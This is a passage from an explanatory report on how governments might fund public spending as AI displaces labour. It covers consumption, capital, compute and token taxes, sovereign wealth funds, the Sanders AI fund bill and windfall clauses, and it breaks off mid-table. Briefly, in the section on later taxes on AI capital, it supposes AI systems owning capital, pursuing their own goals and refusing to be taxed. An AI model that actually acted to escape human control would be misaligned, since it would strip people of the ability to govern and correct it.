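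A consumption tax does not discourage saving. With a 25 percent consumption tax, $100 buys $80 worth of goods today. Saved for a year at 5 percent, it becomes $105 and buys $84 worth, which is still 5 percent more. A 40 percent tax on interest would cut the return to 3 percent. Korinek and Lockwood use this reasoning to prove that replacing a tax on ordinary capital income with a higher consumption tax could make everyone better off. Their proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that nobody's earning power changes over time. Someone who can't borrow and has no savings would pay the higher tax without gaining from the better return on saving.

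In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without workers, the ideal consumption tax rate has no upper limit, because there is no work for the tax to discourage. A very high rate combined with equal payments to everybody would give all households nearly the same standard of living. In practice, people would avoid the tax by buying from untaxed sellers and doing more for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. The resulting economic losses grow roughly with the square of the tax rate, so doubling the rate makes them about four times as large. Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect governments to set different rates for different goods. Raising all US government revenue from a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent, nearly twice the EU's average.

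Shifting from payroll contributions to a consumption tax would also hurt people who live on benefits or savings. If the woman laid off at 40 spent $20,000 a year from her savings, a new 25 percent consumption tax would take $4,000 of it, and a cut in payroll contributions would do nothing for her. Retired people would lose too, as French pensioners did in 2018. Compensating her in full would take $5,000 a year, because she would also pay the tax when she spent the compensation, and giving that amount to every adult would use up much of the revenue.

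### Normal returns and rents

Korinek and Lockwood distinguish between the normal return and rent. The normal return is the profit required to make an investment worthwhile, including compensation for risk. Rent is any profit above that. Suppose investors put $1 billion into a data center and need a profit of $80 million a year to justify it. If it makes $300 million a year, $220 million of that is rent. A 50 percent tax on the rent leaves investors $190 million, so they still build the data center.

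If a data center would earn only $100 million, a 50 percent tax on all profit would leave $50 million, less than investors need, so nobody would build it. A 50 percent tax on the rent alone would take $10 million and leave $90 million, which is enough. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax rents heavily and leave the normal return untaxed as long as consumption taxes raise enough revenue. If evasion or politics keeps consumption taxes too low, they accept some tax on the normal return as the next best choice.

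A cash-flow tax can, in theory, separate rents from the normal return on investment. The firm deducts the whole cost of an investment at once but cannot deduct interest, so the state bears the same share of the cost as it later takes of the proceeds. For this to work, the state must also pay firms that make losses, which governments are reluctant to do. Officials can also wrongly treat a reward for risk as a rent. If nine AI ventures in ten fail, investors will back them only if the tenth pays very well, and a tax on the tenth's profits that ignores the other nine's losses would discourage investment in all of them.

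AI may increase rents, because a few companies could dominate the industry and because radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earths and unique datasets could become more valuable. Land is the classic example of a rent that can be taxed, since nobody can move it abroad or produce less of it to avoid the tax. But natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income, according to an estimate that Growiec and colleagues cite. Social contributions raise 8.8 percent of GDP in the average OECD country, so even taxing away all resource income could not replace them.

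### Taxes on AI capital later

The second stage begins when people no longer consume much of what AI produces. That could happen if a few owners who already had all they wanted reinvested nearly everything, or if AI systems pursued goals of their own. Korinek and Lockwood model an AI system that owns all capital, spends part of its output on its own aims and reinvests the rest. The government can raise revenue from that output only by taxing the capital itself.

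They compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree. A larger harvest now means a smaller tree later. In the simplest version, the best yearly tax on the capital is

$$\tau_K = 1-\beta$$

where *β* is the weight people give to next year's well-being relative to this year's. If *β* is 0.96, the government should take 4 percent of the capital each year. Suppose the capital would otherwise grow by 20 percent a year. After the tax it grows by about 15 percent, and human income from it grows just as fast. If people are less willing to wait for consumption, the best rate rises to about 11 percent and growth drops to about 7 percent. Existing corporate taxes could supply the machinery, but they would need rebuilding. Firms can now deduct depreciation and interest, which exempts much of the normal return and sometimes amounts to a subsidy for investments that firms finance with debt.

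Commenting on an earlier draft in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) agrees that consumption taxes will probably have to grow, but expects little disruption, since most rich countries have a VAT and Americans already save much of their money in tax-free accounts. He worries more about what displaced workers would do. Instead of a large universal basic income, he suggests subsidizing work, including tasks people find meaningful but that pay little today. That would help while employers still want workers at some wage. As demand for labor approached zero, the subsidy would have to cover nearly the whole wage, and the program would become a job guarantee.

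Weinzierl also defends taxes on capital. Economists usually judge them by the investment they discourage, but he thinks they make people more willing to accept the economic system as fair, which could be worth more than the lost growth. His view fits the fact that nearly every government taxes dividends and profits despite the theory, but nobody has estimated the value of that acceptance. He finds the second stage hard to imagine. If people still control AI, the world will be so rich that discouraging some investment hardly matters, and if they don't, he doubts that AI systems would let anyone tax them.

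### Compute, robots and tokens

Many proposals would tax AI directly, through compute (the chips and data centers it runs on) or tokens (the fragments of words that AI models take in and produce). The table compares these taxes with the broader ones. Its last column gives the long-run effect if the government shares the revenue equally, based on Growiec and colleagues' results for the nearest tax they studied.

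| Tax on | What the government taxes | How people avoid it | Side effects | Effect on income inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Household spending | Untaxed sellers, doing more at home | Higher prices for people without wages; misses income that owners save | Narrows it somewhat |
| Capital income | Interest, dividends, profits | Moving assets or profits abroad | Less saving and investment | Narrows it |
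| Rents | Returns above what investors need, including land | Disguising rents as costs or normal returns | Few if officials measure rents well, otherwise less risky investment | Narrows it somewhat |
| Compute | Chips and data centers | Building data centers elsewhere | Less investment in AI; dearer AI for every user | Narrows it |
| Robots | Owning or running robots | Relabeling machines, importing goods that robots made abroad | Slower automation, lower output | Narrows it |
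| Tokens | AI output at the point of sale | Running models on one's own hardware, misreporting counts | Higher prices for AI services | No lasting effect |

Korinek and Lockwood sort these taxes by who uses the machine. A fee on a household's cleaning robot or chatbot subscription is a consumption tax, which they would collect through the VAT. A tax on a factory's robots or a hospital's computing is a tax on production, which pushes firms toward costlier methods and raises the price of whatever they make. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt business use in the first stage, with one exception from earlier work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. While people's work is still valuable, a tax on machines that replace workers may encourage companies to invent machines that help workers instead, but it stops working once machines can do nearly everything.

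Robots are hard to define for tax purposes, and governments have little experience of taxing them. South Korea's so-called robot tax only reduced a tax credit that firms received for investing in automation. Data centers are easier to find. Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to the electricity data centers use. Officials can measure this tax base easily because utilities already meter electricity, but it is harder to tell how much of it powers AI, since the same buildings also run search engines and store files. Companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes. A tax on training AI models could also hit a small firm that adapts an existing model to its own needs. Still, Faivre and Cen point out that tax authorities already know how to collect and audit,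 and that Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes in the Senate.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues for taxing tokens. A 10 percent tax would add ten cents to each dollar of tokens an AI company bills. Only the company sees exactly how its model produced an answer, so it could misreport the count. Irwin and colleagues would make cloud providers, which run the models on their computers, check the count in stages. The providers would first test it from outside, then fall back on the average usage for that type of model, and finally inspect the system from within. Rates would have to vary by language, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Irwin and colleagues list taxing people who run models on their own hardware as an unsolved problem.

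Their tax has a more basic weakness as a replacement for payroll revenue, because they follow Korinek and Lockwood in exempting business use. They present it as a kind of robot tax, which is meant to treat human and automated labor alike, but an insurer that replaced its claims clerks with AI would pay nothing, while a student using a chatbot for homework would pay. The tax would also raise little. If households spent $100 billion a year on AI services, a 10 percent tax would raise $10 billion, compared with roughly $1.8 trillion from American social contributions.

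### Which taxes narrow inequality

Growiec and colleagues ask how each tax would affect the gap between rich and poor in the long run. In their framework, an equal payment to everyone does little to change the relative spread of incomes, so the effect on inequality depends on who pays for it. They assume that AI software eventually becomes so abundant that it earns almost nothing, while the scarce hardware it needs earns nearly everything. A token tax could narrow inequality at first, perhaps by more than a general capital tax, because ownership of AI companies is so concentrated. But its base would shrink to almost nothing as software's earnings fell.

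A tax on capital, including compute and robots, keeps raising revenue because its base grows with the economy. If capital earned all income and the government shared out a 40 percent tax on it equally, the spread of incomes around the average would shrink by 40 percent. The same owners would still hold the capital, though, and would have a strong incentive to move it abroad or lobby for a smaller payment. Giving people capital of their own would spread ownership as well as income. Growiec and colleagues also consider a proposal to sell permits for building robots and compute and pay the proceeds to citizens. It works like a capital tax but is harder to evade because companies pay before they build.

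Growiec and colleagues rank consumption taxes below capital taxes, while Korinek and Lockwood prefer consumption taxes in the first stage. Part of the difference is that Growiec and colleagues measure only inequality and leave out how owners would react, while Korinek and Lockwood account for the investment that a capital tax discourages. The rest depends on how much owners spend. In Korinek and Lockwood's first stage, fortunes are eventually spent, and they are taxed then. But a founder who is worth $100 billion and spends $100 million a year would pay only $25 million a year under a 25 percent consumption tax, however fast the fortune grew. If most capital income went to people who spend so little of their wealth, consumption taxes would miss most of it, and the case for taxing capital would apply well before AI systems had any goals of their own.

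### Why firms would automate anyway

So far the purpose of these taxes has been to raise money, but some economists also want a tax to slow automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms automate so much that they hurt even their own profits, because displaced workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings but bears only a fraction of the lost spending, since the worker also bought from its rivals.

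Let *s* be the saving per automated task, *ℓ* the spending that the whole industry loses, *n* the number of firms, and *k* how quickly tasks get harder to automate. A firm acting alone automates the share *a* of its tasks, while all the firms together would do best to automate *a\**:

$$a = \frac{s-\ell/n}{k} \qquad\qquad a^{*} = \frac{s-\ell}{k}$$

Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does, so the firm saves $70 by automating it. The displaced worker makes up $30 of the lost pay elsewhere and would have spent half of the other $70 of pay in this industry, so the industry loses $35 of sales. Split among seven firms, that loss is $5 each. If the cost of fitting AI into each additional task rises by $1 for every percent of tasks already automated, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks. All seven would earn more at 35 percent, but a firm that held back alone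 would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs and would miss out on the savings.

In this model a basic income raises every firm's sales by the same amount, however much the firm automates, so the most profitable automation rate is still 65 percent. A tax on profits doesn't change that rate either, because a firm that keeps 70 cents of each dollar of profit still makes the most at 65 percent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task would fully correct the problem. In this example the tax would be $30, the loss that each firm imposes on the other six. They don't argue against every basic income. Support that goes only to displaced workers helps because it replaces lost spending. Insurance that restored 70 percent of lost pay instead of 30 percent would narrow the gap between the two automation rates from 30 percentage points to about 13.

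The argument is theoretical, and it depends on other demand not replacing the spending lost when wages fall. The basic version assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, that prices and wages don't adjust in ways that create new jobs, and that AI doesn't let any firm produce more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and still find too much automation. But if displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, the same logic would mean that firms automate too little. A government that cares more about revenue than about reducing automation may see an advantage in a profit tax, which leaves automation unchanged. However, the model has no investors deciding whether to build, so it leaves out the harm that Korinek and Lockwood expect from taxing normal returns.

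### When foreigners own the AI

All of these taxes work best in a country where the owners live, and most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. A European insurer might pay its clerks €15 million a year and replace them with a foreign AI service that costs €10 million. At average EU rates, its government would lose €5.6 million in taxes on the clerks' pay and gain about €1 million from the insurer's extra profit. Any tax on the AI company's profit from the sale would probably go to another government. Large digital companies are also good at recording their profits in low-tax countries, as Irwin and colleagues note.

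Bastani and colleagues estimated the effect for the whole EU. If foreign investors financed all the capital that automation adds, they would own about a fifth of the total, and the deficit would rise by 2.9 points of value added whether or not public services grew with demand. Income paid to foreign owners escapes Europe's consumption taxes and, if governments tax capital income where the owner lives, its capital taxes too. Growth would then no longer fund even existing services. If European governments instead taxed capital where firms use it, the deficit would rise by 0.8 points if services grew with demand and by 0.2 points if they stayed fixed, assuming investors accepted the lower return and kept investing.

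Growiec and colleagues show that foreign ownership may leave a country poorer while narrowing the income gap among its residents, because the richest beneficiaries live elsewhere. Measures of inequality can therefore miss the loss.

Irwin and colleagues see a token tax as part of the answer because a government would collect it where people use AI, wherever the data center is. Poorer countries that rent computing from abroad would then receive some revenue, though the authors recognize that the countries where the big AI companies are based might try to block the tax. But with business use exempt, it would collect nothing from the European insurer. A tax on business use would recover some of the money, but the insurer's customers would probably pay part of it, and its competitors abroad would not be taxed. Taxes on land and electricity are harder to escape, since every data center needs both,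 but they reach only the data centers inside the country.

A government that can't tax foreign AI companies can still buy their shares on the open market and receive dividends. It could not easily demand the shares as a tax, which is what Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed for the largest AI companies in the United States.

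## Sovereign wealth funds and public stakes in AI companies

A government that holds shares in AI companies, whether bought or taken as a tax, has to decide who manages them and how much of the return to spend. Governments with large investments usually set up a sovereign wealth fund (SWF), a state-owned fund whose returns finance public spending or payments to residents. Such a fund needs a source of assets, rules for investment and withdrawals, and a purpose for the money. Alaska's fund has ample assets, but its lawmakers have fought over withdrawals since 2016, while Norway has had less trouble with them.

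### Norway's oil fund

Norway set up its fund, now officially the Government Pension Fund Global, in 1990. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) puts the fund's size at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. Despite its name, the fund doesn't pay pensions directly.

The assets of Norway's sovereign wealth fund come from oil and gas. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent, owns part of many fields itself and holds two-thirds of Equinor, the country's largest producer. The government puts all its net income from these sources into the fund.

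The managers of Norway's sovereign wealth fund may invest only abroad. They keep about 70 percent of the money in shares and most of the rest in bonds, and they may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any listed company. Small stakes in thousands of companies protect Norway against a fall in the oil price. Keeping the money abroad also prevents it from pushing up Norwegian wages and prices.

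Since 2001, a guideline has limited withdrawals from Norway's fund, on average over time, to its expected return after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4 percent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. It may withdraw more in a recession and should withdraw less in a boom. The fund lost 23 percent in 2008 and 14 percent in 2022, but neither loss forced an equal cut in spending because the guideline is based on expected returns. No law requires politicians to follow it, but governments of the left and the right have mostly done so.

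Three percent of $390,000 is $11,700 a year, almost as much as the $12,000 a year that OpenResearch paid its American participants. The money goes into Norway's general budget, not to Norwegians in cash, and covers roughly a quarter of government spending, including hospitals, schools and pensions. Norway's parliament therefore never has to choose between paying a dividend and funding schools, as Alaska's legislature does every year. But no Norwegian has a personal claim on the fund, and someone who loses a job gains from it only through public services and ordinary benefits.

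Norway's parliament approves the broad rules for the country's sovereign wealth fund, the finance ministry writes the managers' instructions, and a branch of the central bank chooses the investments. An ethics council recommends companies to exclude. A minister could not use the fund to rescue a struggling Norwegian factory.

Norway built its fund by saving a surplus, but the American government runs a large deficit. If it borrowed $1 trillion at 4.5 percent to buy shares that returned an average of 7 percent, it would gain an average of $25 billion a year, about $74 per American, but lose money in bad years. President Trump ordered plans for a national fund in February 2025, but officials dropped the idea that year because of worries about the national debt, according to *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026).

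### Assets that people own themselves

Under universal basic capital (UBC), each person owns shares or other investments and keeps the income. They could also sell some to pay for something a yearly payment wouldn't cover, such as a deposit on a home. A later government would find UBC harder to cancel, since it would have to take away people's property. But owners can sell at a bad moment or spend everything at 20, while a fund can keep the capital for people who are not yet born.

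The largest current scheme of this kind is Trump Accounts, which the 2025 tax and spending law created. The government deposits $1,000 for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and parents, employers and other donors can add up to $5,000 a year, as the Washington Examiner's *Bessent announces hedge fund manager Ray Dalio will personally donate* reports. Charities and governments can exceed that limit if they give to a whole class of children, such as everyone born in one state in one year. By law, the accounts may hold only broad American share index funds, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025). The computer entrepreneur Michael Dell and his wife have pledged $6 billion to the accounts.

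Trump Accounts opened for contributions on July 4, 2026. The U.S. Treasury also accepts large gifts of publicly traded shares for them. The money cannot be withdrawn until the child turns 18, and after that the account works much like an individual retirement account.

If the $1,000 in a Trump Account grows by 5 percent a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. A child whose family also pays in $5,000 every year will have about $143,000. Darrick Hamilton, an economist who helped develop the idea of "baby bonds", which give the most to poor children, has called Trump Accounts a way to "address wealth inequality on the cheap", according to Fortune (2025). Connecticut's baby bond program sets aside $3,200 for each child whose birth Medicaid covered.

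These accounts do nothing for people who are already adults. An account that earned 3 percent after inflation would need to start with about $185,000 to pay $1,000 a month to the woman laid off at 40 for the 21 years between her unemployment pay and her pension. Providing one for each of 270 million American adults would cost about $50 trillion.

### How large a fund would have to be

A state fund would face a similar problem of scale. If a fund of size *F* pays out a share *w* each year to *N* people, each gets

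$$D = \frac{wF}{N}$$

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a $7 trillion fund that pays out 5 percent a year, or $350 billion. That would give each of 340 million Americans $1,029. At Norway's payout rate of 3 percent, each would get $618. The $1,029 would cover about five weeks of premiums for the laid-off woman's old health plan.

Paying everyone in the United States $1,000 a month would cost $4.08 trillion a year and require a fund of about $82 trillion at a 5 percent payout, or $136 trillion at 3 percent. The smaller fund would be roughly two and a half times the country's annual economic output. If it consisted of half of every AI company, those companies would have to be worth about $163 trillion together.

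A $7 trillion fund could grow into this role, but how soon depends on how fast the companies grow. If the fund grew 3 percent a year after inflation and payouts, it would reach $82 trillion in 83 years. At 10 percent it would take 26 years, and at 20 percent about 13. Growth of 20 percent would be extraordinary for assets of that size, though people who expect near-complete automation have that sort of growth in mind.

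The payment doesn't have to go to everyone. The same $350 billion would give $1,000 a month to 29 million people, more than four times the current number of unemployed Americans. A fund of this size could support people hurt by a lasting decline in demand for labor, but it could not replace the whole country's wages.

### The Sanders bill, step by step

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. The bill follows a proposal by law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for a tax that companies pay in shares.

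The bill covers any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing hardware, advanced robots, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It therefore applies to chipmakers as well as companies that build models. Treasury would adjust the training threshold each year as methods improve.

A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. The two businesses could not share directors, lend to each other or run joint ventures. Google, for example, would have to separate its AI models and data centers from the search business that uses them. By comparison, AT&T took two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982.

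Each company would then issue enough new shares to give the Treasury 50 percent. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and somebody who owned 10 percent of it would now own 5 percent. The new shares would match the existing classes in proportion, so founders could not be the only holders of shares with extra votes. Whenever the company later issued shares, including to its staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. A company that paid too little would owe a penalty calculated as though the rate were 60 percent.

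An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would control the fund's shares. Its seven members would serve five-year terms. The president would choose them from lists, four supplied by the Senate majority leader and three by the Speaker of the House. A party that controlled both chambers would therefore supply every list, though no more than four commissioners could belong to one party. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, and they could not work for one for five years after leaving the commission.

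The commission would vote the fund's shares and place as many directors as it could on each company's board. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could pursue these goals even if doing so reduced profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a shareholder resolution on its own but would need another shareholder's support to pass one.

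The yearly payout would be 5 percent of the fund's average market value, minus running costs. It could go to cash payments or to services such as health care, education and housing. But the bill only authorizes this spending, so Congress would still have to approve it every year, as Alaska's legislature does for its dividend.

### Smaller stakes, voluntary and otherwise

Sam Altman first offered the Trump administration shares in OpenAI in 2025. Semafor reported that he had in mind a hybrid of the Alaska Permanent Fund and Trump Accounts. *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* (Munis, 2026) reports that he met Sanders in June 2026 and told him that the public should own part of the AI companies, but that he couldn't support a 50 percent stake.

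In July, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026) described early talks about a smaller offer. Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute 5 percent of its shares to a common fund. The Decoder reported that the talks were still "conceptual" and that the plan might need an act of Congress. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would join.

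A 5 percent stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation. Paying out 5 percent of the stake's value each year would give each American $6. If every company in Sanders's $7 trillion estimate gave the same share, the annual payout would be about $100 per person.

Trump said in June that "the American public essentially becomes a partner" in the companies. Mueller reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea.

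Vice President JD Vance favors what he calls "pre-distribution", in which ordinary people own a stake before wealth accumulates elsewhere. He argued in a podcast interview that cash dividends make poor people dependent on the rich and have never produced a stable society, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. He compared the stake to collective bargaining but didn't say how it would work, and a Trump Account worth $2,400 at 18 would give its owner very little bargaining power.

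In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British Labour MP Liam Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund. It would expand Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million venture fund, and take a share of the gains whenever public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a company make a profit. Electricity is an obvious example, since 315 more data-center projects have applied to connect to the British grid and Microsoft has been offered connections as late as 2033. A company might willingly give up some shares to move up the queue.

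Byrne mainly wants to make AI more welcome. In a poll he cites, 65 percent of Britons expected the economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7 percent expected everyone to share them fairly. He fears that distrust will slow the adoption Britain needs for its productivity. His plan forces no transfers, but it reaches only companies that want something from the British state. A 5 percent payout on £500 million would give each resident about 36 pence a year, so the fund would have to become many times larger before it could pay for much.

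| Plan | Owner of the shares | How the shares arrive | Latest documented position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | State fund | Compulsory, 50% | In the Senate Finance Committee in August 2026 |
| OpenAI's offer | Shared public fund | Voluntary, 5% | Early talks in July 2026 |
| Trump administration | Trump Accounts or a state fund | Undecided | No published details as of July 2026 |
| Byrne's fund | British state fund | In return for public support | One lawmaker's proposal, August 2026 |
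| Trump Accounts | Children | $1,000 deposit, family payments and gifts | Open since July 2026 |

Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* called it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sanders could then reintroduce it under the new Democratic majorities, but Trump could veto it.

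### Cash from companies that pay no dividends

Sanders told reporters that his payments would come from dividends on the fund's shares. The companies would have to pay private shareholders the same amount, so a $350 billion payout would require $700 billion of dividends in total. That is roughly what all S&P 500 companies paid in 2025. Many of the most valuable AI companies make no profit, and those that do spend much of it on data centers. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Mueller that he expected no normal dividends "for a very long time".

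The fund could sell shares instead. Roll Call reported that the bill would prohibit this, but the text bars only payouts that would require a sale. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, expect regular sales but think the fund is large enough to keep its influence. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, replies that each sale shrinks the government's stake until there may be no revenue left.

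Avi-Yonah is right about control but too pessimistic about revenue. If the fund sold 5 percent of its holding every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50 percent to 30 percent after ten years and 18 percent after twenty. The remaining stake would still gain value as long as the companies' value grew by more than about 5.3 percent a year. The sales would raise cash but reduce the public's voting power, and the commission would lose its power to block company decisions, which Sanders considers one of the main points of the bill.

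### What half of a company is worth

The $7 trillion estimate uses current share prices, which assumes that investors would value the companies as highly after the transfer as before. If a company is worth $100 billion and the government takes half, the fund holds $50 billion. If investors then fear political interference or a second tax and value the company 30 percent lower, the fund holds $35 billion. A 30 percent drop across all the companies would cut the yearly payment from $1,029 to $720.

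Economists usually regard a one-time tax on existing wealth as less harmful than a recurring one, because nobody can undo an investment already made. Sanders's tax would be a one-time tax only for today's large companies. A start-up would lose half its shares once its sales passed $200 million. Early investors would know this when deciding whether to back it, and they would need to expect the company to be worth about twice as much to earn the same return.

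The tax on later share issues would also make it expensive to raise money. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company sells $10 billion of new shares. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the fund must still own half, so its stake rises to $55 billion. The new investors own $10 billion, which leaves the old private owners with $45 billion, down from $50 billion. The company could avoid that loss by borrowing instead, but heavy debt is dangerous for a company with uncertain profits.

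Ordinary savers would also bear part of the cost. Eight large technology companies with substantial AI activities account for more than 40 percent of the S&P 500's value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). If the tax halved the value of savers' stakes in all eight, someone with $100,000 in an S&P 500 index fund would lose about $20,000. The actual loss would be smaller, because the tax applies only to the companies' AI businesses. Children with Trump Accounts would also lose money, since those accounts hold the same shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that the cost falls mainly on people with the greatest ability to pay. That is broadly true, because the rich own most shares, but some middle-class savers would need many years of $1,029 payments to recover their losses.

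Analysts interviewed by The Center Square expected the tax to push AI businesses abroad and put American companies at a disadvantage. Under the bill, a company that moved its legal home overseas would still count as American if its former shareholders kept more than half of the stock, or if it kept its management and a significant part of its business in the United States. These rules would stop companies from avoiding the tax by moving only their legal home, but a researcher could still found the next company in London or Singapore, and the U.S. government would struggle to make a Chinese rival issue it shares.

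### Depending on one industry

Payments from an AI fund would rise and fall with one volatile industry. The fund would own chipmakers, model developers and data centers, whose prices tend to fall together. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost about 36 percent of its value in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service, American share prices in August 2026 were historically high relative to profits, which left them vulnerable to another fall.

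If the $7 trillion fund lost a quarter of its value, a 5 percent payout would shrink from $1,029 to $772 per person. The bill bases the payout on the average of the fund's month-end values within a single year, which would hardly soften a fall that lasted all year. If the bill used a five-year average instead, and the fund had held $7 trillion in each of the four previous years, the payment would drop only to $978.

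Sanders says the public cannot lose because the government would be given the shares rather than buy them. It is true that the government would not have spent money on the shares that it could then lose. But once the fund paid for health care or rent, a fall in its value would mean a cut in services or a call for new taxes, and job losses might be rising at the same time. Revenue from capital gains taxes would fall as well.

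Supporters have a better answer than Sanders's, which is that a fund holding only AI companies insures people against losing wages to AI. If machines replaced workers on a large scale, the machines' owners would probably become much richer, and the fund's payments would grow just as wages fell. An index fund would do this less well because it also holds companies whose customers would have lost their jobs. If AI disappointed investors and shares fell, as some feared in 2026, most people would still have their wages.

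This insurance could fail if competition drove AI prices so low that customers kept the gains and the companies earned little, while displaced workers still needed support. If hardware ends up earning most of the profits, as Growiec and colleagues expect, it would matter more that the bill covers chips and data centers than that it covers AI models. Norway spreads its money over thousands of companies because nobody knows which will prosper. The commission could sell some AI shares and do the same, but the bill does not require it to.

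### In court

The Congressional Research Service says the companies or their shareholders may challenge the constitutionality of Sanders's bill. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. It also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, such as a tax on land, among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a tax on a few dozen companies. The bill therefore describes its tax as an excise on AI activity, which Congress would not have to divide among the states. The companies would argue that a levy of half their shares is still a tax on property or a seizure.

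Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to rebuild its oyster beds. The decision supports their claim that a tax need not be collected in cash. It is weaker support for taking half of a company with its voting rights, and Maryland, as a state, did not have to follow the federal rule on direct taxes.

The commission's independence could also be challenged in court. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the body to the Federal Reserve. But since 2020 the Supreme Court has repeatedly narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from removal. If the president could dismiss commissioners at will, he would in effect control half the votes in every large American AI company.

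A voluntary transfer avoids the arguments about tax and property, but Congress might still have to create the fund. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute says the president cannot establish one by executive order.

### Owner and regulator at once

A government that owns part of an AI company gains when the company does well, but it also decides which models are safe to release. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) made this point about OpenAI's offer. If a safety rule delayed a product and cut $100 billion from a company's value, the public would lose $5 billion with a 5 percent stake and $50 billion with a 50 percent stake. DeHaven adds that the government also buys from these companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them.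 Zuckerman suspects that the companies want a public fund partly to protect themselves from regulation and competition.

Dean Baker, an economist whose work Avi-Yonah discusses, argues that owning stakes in AI companies need not stop the government from regulating them, since the 21 percent corporate tax already gives it a share of every profitable company's earnings and it regulates those companies anyway. But the tax covers all companies, so a rule that moves profit from one to another costs the Treasury little. A fund that holds only AI companies would lose money if a rule shifted business from them to other companies. The fund would also make the conflict between profit and regulation visible to voters, who might oppose a safety rule that reduced their yearly check.

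Avi-Yonah warns that if AI caused serious harm, voters would blame the government for not having used its shares to prevent it. Sanders's bill would give the commission the power to intervene and legally require it to promote public safety and publish its votes every quarter. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, objects that government directors would slow innovation and deprive customers of new products. Sanders would consider some of that delay a success, because he wants the public to be able to stop harmful developments.

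Norway keeps the conflict between owning companies and regulating them manageable. Its oil fund holds small stakes in foreign companies that the Norwegian government mostly doesn't regulate. The state also owns a large domestic company, Equinor, but separate agencies enforce the safety rules. An American fund that owned half of the country's AI industry would resemble the state's ownership of Equinor much more than the oil fund, so the United States would need a regulator that neither the commission nor the White House could pressure.

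Avi-Yonah favors a "golden share", a single share with special rights such as a veto over major decisions, like the one the American government holds in US Steel. It would let the government block dangerous decisions, but it would carry little interest in the company's profits and so would not fund public spending. A non-voting stake of 5 percent would give the government money to spend but no power to block decisions.

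Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider voluntary deals the worst choice because a company could offer shares in exchange for lighter regulation, and this president or the next could undo the contract without asking the public. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that OpenAI's offer became public days after Washington had delayed the release of one of its models. The talks had been going on for more than a year, so the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI was offering shares for lighter regulation, but every voluntary deal between a company and its regulator will raise that suspicion. A company could reduce the suspicion by committing before it needed a favor and by giving the money to someone other than the government.

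## Windfall clauses: company promises to share very large profits

A company can also promise the public a share of profits it has not yet earned. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI developers sign a contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever exceed anything a company has earned before. They worked at Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI, and OpenAI was one of their funders. The proposal requires no legislation, but it relies on companies signing early, before any of them knows which will become enormously rich.

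### The schedule

The payment would depend on a company's yearly profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. If AI made the world economy much larger, the thresholds would rise with it. O'Keefe and colleagues offered these rates as an illustration. The dollar amounts assume world output of $120 trillion, roughly today's level.

| Profit, % of gross world product | Profit in dollars | Share of profit in this bracket that the company donates |
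|---|---|---|
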